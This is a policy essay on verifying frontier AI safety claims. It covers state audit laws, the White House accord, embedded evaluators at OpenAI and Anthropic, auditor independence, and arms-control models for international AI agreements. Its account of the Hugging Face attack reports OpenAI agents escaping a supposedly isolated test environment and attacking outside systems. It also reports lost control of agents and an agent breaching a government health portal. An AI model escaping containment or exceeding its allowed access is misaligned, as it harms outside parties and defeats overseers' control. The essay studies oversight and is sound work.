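In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about auditors. Neither makes a developer hire one, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. The first law, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly lets companies release a model without an audit. It also lets the state recognise some auditors as independent verification organisations if they have enough technical expertise and are independent of the companies they assess.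 A developer that commissions an audit under the state's standards gains some legal benefit, because the audit is relevant, though not decisive, if somebody sues over harm from the model. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it.

The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that state law requires, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Newsom has since brought some of the work forward. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives May 2027 as the deadline for the criteria that verification organisations must meet and December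 2027 for key work on the register.

Experts appointed by Newsom recommended much stronger rules in November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that independent testing would become compulsory during training, development and deployment, and that the state would set the baseline standards. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident. They would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. That figure would help a regulator look for undeclared work, though it would still come from the developer. The legislature was due to return on 7 December, and these remain proposals until it acts.

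New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it relies on published safety plans and incident reports, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 is the first of these state laws to require independent auditors to check developers' safety claims every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The audits are required from 2028.

### Suing over a safety claim

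California has already tried another route to a sanction, a lawsuit. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it said, OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

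The suit relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that his office served the company with a subpoena in October. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these cases itself, and they are not confirmed attacks on outsiders. Unlike an evaluator whom the company has invited in, an attorney general can legally compel it to provide such information.

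Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 cases counted as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant, so the court order would matter far more. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. Even if the state wins, a lawsuit like this comes after the harm, so it would be a poor way to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

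### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises. Each company promises to put controls on its models, have an internal team check them, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the work.

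Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet to set the standards themselves. The accord has no penalty for breaking a promise, though a company that publicly promised an audit and never had one might face a deception claim like California's.

Another weakness is that auditors judge a company's controls against the company's own intentions. They assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. If a company designs a filter to block only the crudest questions about weapons, and the filter does that, an auditor could truthfully report that it works. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues wanted auditors to apply outside standards as well.

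The table compares the accord with the laws. None of them uses the AI Assurance Levels, so the last column is the author's judgement.

| Rules | What the developer reports | Who checks it | What access they can compel | Rough level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model documents, training summary, handling of major risks | The AI Office, when it decides to | Documents, the model, source code | Below AAL-1 on paperwork alone; up to AAL-2 in a full evaluation |
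| California SB 53 | Safety framework, risk summaries, serious incidents | Nobody routinely; the attorney general if he suspects a violation | Records and testimony in an investigation | Below AAL-1 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing extra | An auditor, if the developer hires one | None | Whatever level the developer buys |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety plans, incidents | State officials | Records in an investigation | Below AAL-1 |
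| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Safety plans, incidents | An independent auditor every year | What the annual audit needs | AAL-1, perhaps AAL-2 |
| White House accord | What it chooses to publish | An auditor the company picks | None | Depends on the contract |

An audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 could give a regulator useful evidence about the test claim. None of these rules appears to require the AAL-3 audit needed to verify the no-other-run claim.

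### What outside reviewers saw at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, both examined the Hugging Face attack. METR's August 2026 report, which it called a brief independent investigation, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Counts like these must come largely from the developer's own logs, which may be incomplete.

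The terms of access are clearer for a separate pilot, in which METR and Redwood examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them escorted on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that stayed in the building.

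METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI later told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. A regulator reading their findings would therefore know that the monitoring was faulty in July but have only OpenAI's word that it had improved by October. OpenAI was also expanding the system during the review, while the researchers assessed it as it stood on or before the review's first day.

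OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose anything it removed. This makes the summary hard for outsiders to use, because they can't tell whether any problems were taken out.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company with roughly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could watch a model's development over months instead of testing it in the last week before release.

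Anthropic's first choice for an embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

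Negotiations with other evaluators soon turned to who would control the reports. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But in early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that it reserved the right to approve reports only from evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. The companies' concern is partly justified, because the details that show how risky a model is can also be the ones competitors would most like to have.

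By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk-assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with only METR so far in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work against their developers and that the models did not try to do so while OpenAI's staff were using them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge because evaluators get the resources OpenAI selects for each assessment instead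 of an employee's general access.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| Team | Two people for three weeks | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Code, documents and some staff, under escort | Close to that of risk-assessment staff | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
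| Publication | A broad summary | METR's own assessments | Two reports |
| Redactions | The company's decision; evaluators could not independently disclose them | Narrow categories only; METR can comment on them | Confidential material; Apollo can explain how they limit its conclusions |

Under its terms, Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an engineer told Apollo that the team had trained the model on the weapons questions, but no document showed this and OpenAI would not confirm it, the public would learn only that Apollo had asked a question that OpenAI had not answered.

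Employees also have to feel free to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, colleagues who believe the two may be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

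Anthropic's arrangement with METR is probably the closest any developer has come to AAL-2 across a whole company, again in the author's judgement. METR's researchers might also notice signs of an undisclosed training run, since they work alongside staff who could know about one, but this is a much weaker check than compute accounting. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replies that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice, and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Bank examiners also have legal powers, while Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered these arrangements and no law obliges them to continue.

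### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be lenient. A METR employee told a California Senate hearing in October that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies keep working with them. SB 813 forbids verification organisations from accepting fees that depend on their findings. But a company can still choose its auditor, so an auditor that reports problems may not be hired again.

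A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a stronger remedy. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements, and later paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment does not show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package.

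California's experts recommended something similar to the first of these changes. The state would assign auditors to companies and could revoke the licence of an auditor who was not independent enough. This would remove much of the soft pressure, because a developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work.

Repeating measurements would be harder in AI audits. Two competent people who measure the same chimney should get nearly the same number, so a large difference suggests that one of them is careless or dishonest. A second auditor could likewise check a model's results on a fixed set of weapons questions by running the committed model again. But Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), says that results vary more as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system or to several agents working together.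 Two honest auditors could then disagree, and a dishonest one could use that variation to excuse a false result.

### Too few auditors

Assigning auditors works only if there are enough of them. One organisation, METR, took part in the Hugging Face review, the July pilot, a separate investigation of incidents at Anthropic, and the embedded work at both companies. If several states required audits of every large developer, the same few organisations could not do them all.

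Some safeguards for independence worsen the shortage. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but each specialist could serve only one company at a time. AB 1405 bars an auditing firm from assigning anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the same company in the previous 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The rule is sensible, but people who recently did the work often understand it best.

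A lack of money also limits the supply of auditors. Most evaluators are non-profits, and those that refuse payment from developers need other funding. A levy on all developers, paid into a common fund as in Gujarat, could support more auditors without tying any of them to one client. Large accounting and security firms could also enter the market. Their staff know how to test a company's records, but not necessarily how to find a dangerous ability in a model. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. She heads a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has a financial interest in the answer. A public register helps only if the state has specialists who can recognise a bad audit.

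### Audits that only tick boxes

An audit can be useless even if the auditor is independent. Under AB 1405, an audit report has to describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and under SB 53 the developer writes its own framework. An auditor could therefore accurately report that a company had held every meeting and signed every form its framework required, even if the framework was weak.

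California's experts want state standards so that companies can't set their own pass marks. BSA, a trade group for software companies, objected to SB 813, arguing that official recognition would favour particular methods before the field had matured. Its members would rather avoid new audit rules, but the science supports part of the objection. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings where the model was tested. If a law made today's weapons questions the standard, the test would soon measure how well developers had prepared for those questions.

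A regulator could specify which risks an auditor must examine and how much access the company must give, and let auditors change their methods as models change. AB 1405 already requires each report to describe the limits of the audit. For example, an auditor who had only queried the model would have to disclose that in the report, and the regulator could demand a deeper check before relying on the result.

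## How states would verify an AI agreement with each other

Illinois can make a developer hire an auditor, and California can sue a developer it accuses of lying, but nobody has such power over the United States or China. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, can hear disputes only between governments that have accepted its authority, and nobody can realistically force a great power to obey a ruling. Governments in an AI agreement would therefore either make each decision themselves or agree in advance to let an international body make it.

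Arms-control treaties divide this work into steps. The table applies them to an agreement that bans training runs above 10^26 operations.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline declaration | Each state lists its AI chips, data centres and large training runs | The declaring state |
| Routine inspection | Inspectors visit some of the listed sites and compare them with the list | The other state or an agency picks the sites, within a yearly quota |
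| Query | The verifier asks about something that doesn't fit | The verifier asks; the prover decides how fully to answer |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors go to a suspected site at short notice | The suspicious state, unless a council stops it; the host can still lock the gate |
| Judgement | Governments decide whether the prover broke the rule | Each government for itself, or the members by a vote |
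| Response | Sanctions, resumed training or withdrawal | Mostly each government for itself |

### Declarations and routine inspections

New START, in force from 2011 until February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Twice a year, each side gave the other a database of its missiles, bombers and launchers, with their locations and a unique identifier for each missile and bomber. Between these exchanges, each side notified the other of changes. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. By early 2023, the two governments had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications and carried out 328 inspections.

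Eighteen visits a year is not many for a large nuclear force, but detailed declarations made those visits much more useful. The inspectors named the site only after they had arrived in the country, and at a missile base they could choose a missile and count its warheads. An officer who entered a false number could not know whether inspectors would pick that missile, and the number also had to be consistent with every later notification about the missile.

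The same quota would achieve less in data centres. Suppose a state declares 200 of them, three are secretly taking part in a forbidden training run, and inspectors would recognise the run at any of the three. Eighteen random visits over a year would have about a 25% chance of reaching at least one of those sites. If the run lasts only three months, the chance falls to about 7%. A missile usually stays in service for years, so inspectors who miss it this year may find it next year, but a training run can end before they arrive.

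Cameras, network taps or other equipment would therefore have to keep records between visits. Inspectors would mainly confirm that the equipment was genuine and that nobody had tampered with it, and 18 visits might well be enough for that.

### Sites missing from the declaration

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors went about twice a year to Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, to check the fuel that Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The inspectors did their job as the rules then defined it, but they learned that the right to check a list is not enough if the host state decides what goes on it.

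The agency could already request a special inspection elsewhere, but this power was hard to use. When it demanded access to two more sites in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, made wider access more routine. States that join it must report activities that might support a secret programme, such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can usually visit a location with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of nuclear material, which are very hard to remove completely.

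An AI version could cover chip factories, large purchases of cooling equipment and new power connections. Inspectors would have no equivalent of the dust, so they would depend much more on records made during the work.

States join the Additional Protocol voluntarily, and inspectors can later lose the access it gives them. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, during its dispute with the United States over sanctions.

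### From a query to a challenge inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member with doubts about another can ask for an explanation, and the other has ten days to reply. If the doubts remain, the member can demand a challenge inspection. The convention's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if the request is frivolous or abusive. Stopping it takes three-quarters of the members, or 31 votes. This rule favours inspection, because a suspected state has no veto and is unlikely to find 31 supporters in 12 hours.

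Before the pandemic, inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention made about 240 routine visits a year to chemical companies, but no member state had demanded a challenge inspection. Such a demand is a serious public accusation. It may reveal what a spy has reported, it embarrasses the accuser if the inspectors find nothing, and the accused state may respond with a demand of its own. States usually find it easier to ask questions in private.

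An AI agreement could make short-notice visits less dramatic by giving each state a few a year to use at any site without stating a reason. A government acting on a secret tip could then send inspectors to the suspected data centre without revealing that it had a tip. The host would object that its rival could use the visits to look around its most sensitive sites, so it would probably insist on managed access and a low quota.

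The chemical inspection timetable is also too slow for computers, because about five days can pass between the notice and the team's entry, and an operator can destroy the keys to encrypted files in minutes. An AI agreement would have to require the host to preserve all records and leave the cabling alone from the moment it received the request. Cryptographic commitments would help because a host that had already committed to a file could not replace it with an innocent one. The host could still delete the file, but would then have to explain why it could not produce the file it had committed to.

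### When the evidence is ambiguous

Suppose state B declares that it is using 30,000 chips to answer customers' questions, but a network tap shows the chips exchanging data in the pattern of a large training run. If state A previously put the chance of a forbidden run at 5%, and this pattern is ten times as likely with a forbidden run as without one, A should now put the chance at about 34%.

A sends a query, and B refuses to answer. If states that cheat refuse three times as often as honest states, the chance that B is cheating rises to 61%. B then lets inspectors in, and they find nothing. If inspectors find evidence four times in five when a run has taken place, the chance falls to 24%.

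The numbers are invented, but it is realistic that A is still much more suspicious after an inspection that finds nothing than it was before the alarm. Governments that trust B to different degrees will also disagree about the same evidence, even if they all argue in good faith. One that initially saw a 20% chance that B was violating the agreement would now be at 60%, while a friend of B's that started at 1% would be at less than 6%.

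The United States and Russia had a dispute like this over the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. In 2014, the US publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile with a range within those limits. Russia denied it and later said the missile's maximum range was 480 km. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so the US had no right to inspect the missile. The treaty's special commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling the matter. Russia kept the missile, and the US left the treaty in August 2019.

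The alternative is to let a group of states vote on whether a country has broken the agreement. The IAEA's 35-member board can find a state in breach of its safeguards agreement and report it to the UN Security Council. A vote carries more weight with other countries than an accusation by a rival, but it takes time, and members may side with their allies. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The board found Iran in breach in September 2005, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the plant became public.

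An AI agreement would need provisional measures that begin within days and do not require anyone to admit guilt, because a judgement that took four years would come long after a three-month training run had ended. Baker and colleagues' suggestion that a prover switch off some of its computers during an investigation would be one such measure. At $3 an hour for each chip, switching off 30,000 chips for two weeks would cost about $30 million. The accuser could agree to pay this if the suspicion proved unfounded, which would compensate an honest prover and discourage careless accusations.

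The payment would not settle cases like the one where A still sees a 24% chance that B cheated. In such cases, the two sides could agree on extra monitoring of the site for several months. This would give A better evidence without requiring B to accept a verdict that it cheated.

### Countermeasures and withdrawal

In international law, a countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation but is allowed as a response to another state's breach. It must be proportionate and should be meant to bring the other state back into compliance. If state B broke a limit on AI training, state A could respond with a training run of the same size. This would deny B a lead, but it would also create a second instance of the danger the limit was meant to prevent. Trade sanctions or a ban on chip sales would avoid this, but they work only if B depends on A's trade or chips.

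A could also demand that B delete the forbidden model. Inspectors could watch B erase the weights from every declared machine and still not know whether someone had kept a copy elsewhere. By contrast, when the US and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, each could be confident that a missile its inspectors had seen cut up could not be used again.

Most arms-control treaties allow a state to leave after giving notice, typically three to six months. With 300,000 H100 chips, a run of 10^26 operations takes less than ten days, so a state that stopped complying on the first day of a 90-day notice period could finish nine such runs before the period ended. A longer notice period would not solve this. The other side would need to know on the first day that the cameras had stopped working, and be ready to respond before the notice expired.

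### An agreement without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons, but its members created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped write it and then ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of workers for nearly two decades. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. Russia complained in 2022, alleging that the US was supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine. Its proposal for an investigation got two votes in favour and three against, with ten abstentions.

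The members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections to the treaty. After six years of talks, the chairman presented a draft protocol of about 210 pages in early 2001, which provided for declarations, visits and investigations. The US rejected it that July. American officials argued that the checks would not catch a determined cheat, because small laboratories can make biological weapons with equipment that also makes vaccines. They also feared that inspections would expose the secrets of drug companies and of research on defences against biological attack. Supporters of the protocol replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier.

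The protocol failed largely because the most powerful member thought inspections would reveal a lot about honest laboratories and little about dishonest ones. An AI agreement covering small models could face the same objection, while a limit on very large training runs would mostly avoid it.

### What different AI agreements would demand

Harack and colleagues divide possible AI agreements into five families. They take an example of each and judge whether states could verify it today and whether they could after five years of serious effort. For the regulation family they give two examples, because their verdicts on the two are so different.

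| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate possible misuse | The same |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate possible misuse | The same |
| Pool resources | Working together towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
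| Regulate | Rules on data-centre computing | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Pooling is relatively easy to verify because the members of a joint institution can normally see what it does with their contributions. Harack and colleagues mention the European Coal and Steel Community, which dealt with industries its members considered vital to their security. By contrast, a state that gives away knowledge or chips can usually confirm that they arrived, but has much less control over what the recipient does with them. Five more years of research would improve this only slightly.

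The verdicts rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can split a training run among many sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly reduce the compute they need. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover. A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. But "yes after five years" is a forecast that depends on serious effort by states, which means building the equipment and not only holding diplomatic meetings.

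An agreement to notify each other of incidents would require the least of states. A state would break it by staying silent, and its rival could not easily confirm that silence meant nothing had happened. But the victim will sometimes find out anyway. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese investigators might trace the attack before Washington reported it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Incidents that stay inside a company would be far harder for a rival to discover, and some of these may be the most useful warnings.

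States can share the methods of their safety tests or the results. If they share only methods, there is little to verify, because each state can check the other's method by trying it on its own models. The main risk is that a list of good questions about biological weapons also helps someone who wants to build them. If they share results, each state has to know that the other ran the agreed test on the real model. That requires most of the tools needed to check declared models, but not a search for hidden data centres.

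Verifying a training limit requires both checking declared work and searching for undeclared work. A missed violation also matters most under this kind of agreement, because one hidden training run could give the violator the advantage that the other side gave up.

Rules on AI weapons are even harder to verify. Suppose two states agree that a person must approve every drone strike. Inspectors could watch a drone wait for approval in a demonstration, and an hour later its owner could install software that skips the approval without changing how the drone looks. To rule this out, inspectors would need continuing access to the software of weapons in use, which would also help them find ways to defeat those weapons. Data centres are easier to check because they stay in one place and can be monitored with equipment outside the chips.

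### Two ways to start a training limit

Scher and Thiergart's proposals suit governments that want a limit soon and are willing to accept a lot of intrusion. Most of their measures, including counting chips and restricting the cables that connect them, could begin with existing technology.

If the devices in Baker and colleagues' six layers worked, inspectors would eventually need to see less of what the host was doing. The first few years would be harder because only the three layers that rely on people would be ready.

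The two proposals are fairly compatible. An agreement could begin with chip counts and restricted cabling, then relax the restrictions at sites where taps had worked reliably for some time. Scher and Thiergart's approach seems more realistic if a serious accident suddenly made governments want an agreement. Without such a shock, governments would probably prefer to pay for years of engineering before they let a rival's inspectors touch the cables.

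### Why sceptics doubt a verifiable treaty

Even if all this equipment works, the treaty may give too little warning when a state leaves it. The INF Treaty destroyed missiles, so a state that changed its mind would have needed years to rebuild its force. A state that leaves an AI agreement still has its chips, engineers and data. A million H100s can perform 10^26 operations in less than three days. Even perfect monitoring would then give the other side less than three days' warning of a model that might produce a lasting advantage, which is probably too little time to organise sanctions.

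A government that would rather race on AI will not change its mind because an agreement can be verified. The states whose signatures matter most see AI as central to their rivalry. VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, says China is close enough to the US to believe it can catch up. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be near the limit of what the two countries' relationship can support.

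Military work makes this problem worse. A state could move a forbidden training run to a military base if the agreement exempted armed forces, but including them would require the state to open some of its most secret buildings to inspectors. The sceptic concludes that a treaty would restrain the side that complied and reassure the public while the other side continued the forbidden work.

The short warning time is less damaging because both sides can restart quickly. If A learns within a day that B has resumed training, and A's chips are ready, B gains a lead of about a day. The lead depends on how late A finds out and how long A takes to respond, not on the length of the run. Physical restrictions can give A more time. If B needed a month to rewire its data centres for a large run, and inspectors noticed the work early, A would have most of a month to act.

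This reply fails if a small lead can grow very fast, for example because the new model speeds up research for the next one, or if B has chips that A does not know about. For military sites, the best answer so far is the neutral data centre and tamper-resistant devices that Harack and colleagues propose, but states have not built either. The sceptics are therefore right that rivals could not sign a strict training limit today and rely on it. Their claim that no such treaty will ever be verifiable is much weaker, because it assumes the engineering will fail when no one has seriously tried it.

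### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and China held their first AI dialogue under the current arrangement in September 2026, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. After Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "AI". Neither quoted passage mentions inspections or any other way to check what the other side reports.

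The governments also left open which incidents should trigger a message and what information it should contain, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist who spoke to VOA, expects each government to need a domestic rule requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, because it can only pass on incidents it knows about. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold and probably assign technical staff. He suggests that a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

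A working channel could later help with verification. If a sensor raised an alarm under a future agreement, the staff who run the channel could query the other state and would already know whom to call. But a state might also use the channel to give false reassurance by calling a deliberate attack an accident, and that claim would be difficult to contradict.

Bessent set out his expectations for the next talks on 10 November. He wanted the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange of methods would be among the easiest kinds of cooperation to verify.

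Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the next day they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China said in its account that AI should remain under human control but named no limits on military systems. In *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, Volný asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If only the operation needs approval, a single approval could cover thousands of strikes that software then selects.

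In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi promised that people would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding between Trump and Xi covers many more decisions, so it is harder to check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. Trump has often rejected guardrails, so the announcement is a change, but it came four days after his Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented in other countries.

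The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or whether anybody raised verification, which was not on Bessent's stated agenda. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

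## Whether domestic checks could support an international agreement

A government can warn a rival about an AI incident only if it knows about the incident, so even the US–China channel depends on what companies have to report to their own governments. A stricter agreement could depend on domestic rules much more, with each state checking its own developers and the others checking only that it did so properly. Harack and colleagues call this indirect verification. In direct verification, another state or an international body examines the companies and data centres itself.

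They expect verifiers to prefer the direct route, because it gives more reliable information, and provers to prefer the indirect one, because a domestic regulator can keep secrets from foreigners. A government that is both a verifier and a prover will probably want its own companies checked indirectly and its rival's companies checked directly.

### How aviation certifies regulators

International checks on civil aviation are indirect. Governments agree on minimum safety standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Each country writes the standards into its own law, and its aviation authority licenses the airlines and crews. ICAO audits the authority instead of the airlines. It checks whether the country has the necessary laws and whether its officials can apply them, and it can flag a "significant safety concern" if they can't oversee their airlines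 properly.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does not punish countries that fail its audits. Other countries decide whether to let their planes in, and some make their own checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses foreign authorities and can bar a country's airlines from the United States. China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO standards. A country that fails can also get help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from four countries went there to train staff, and Kyrgyzstan resolved the concern the audit had raised.

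The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, sends experts from some member governments to evaluate other governments. They check a country's laws and, separately, whether the laws achieve 11 practical outcomes. In 2022, 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. But money laundering is hard to measure, so nobody can easily tell how much the better laws prevented.

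Nuclear safeguards combine domestic and international checks. Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors then measure some of it themselves.

### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes applying the aviation model to AI. An International AI Organization would certify states, not companies. In the paper's sketch, a certified state would require licences for any model trained with more than, say, 10^24 operations, for the company that trains it, and for any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A thousand H100s would take about a month to perform 10^24 operations. Data-centre operators would have to account for every chip they bought and turn away unlicensed developers.

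Certified states would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell them chips. The certifying organisation could make these trade bans a condition of certification. Governments often leave it to others to punish a violator, because doing so is expensive and loses them goodwill. Under this rule, the ban would apply automatically, and a government would have to make an effort to avoid it. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could break down if a few large markets left.

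The domestic regulator would act as a "firewall", so that foreign officials never saw a developer's code. Small states could ask the organisation to inspect companies on their behalf.

In the running example, the national regulator would rerun the weapons test and track the developer's chips. The rival state would learn that the regulator had the legal powers and staff to do both, but would get no direct evidence about the model or other training runs.

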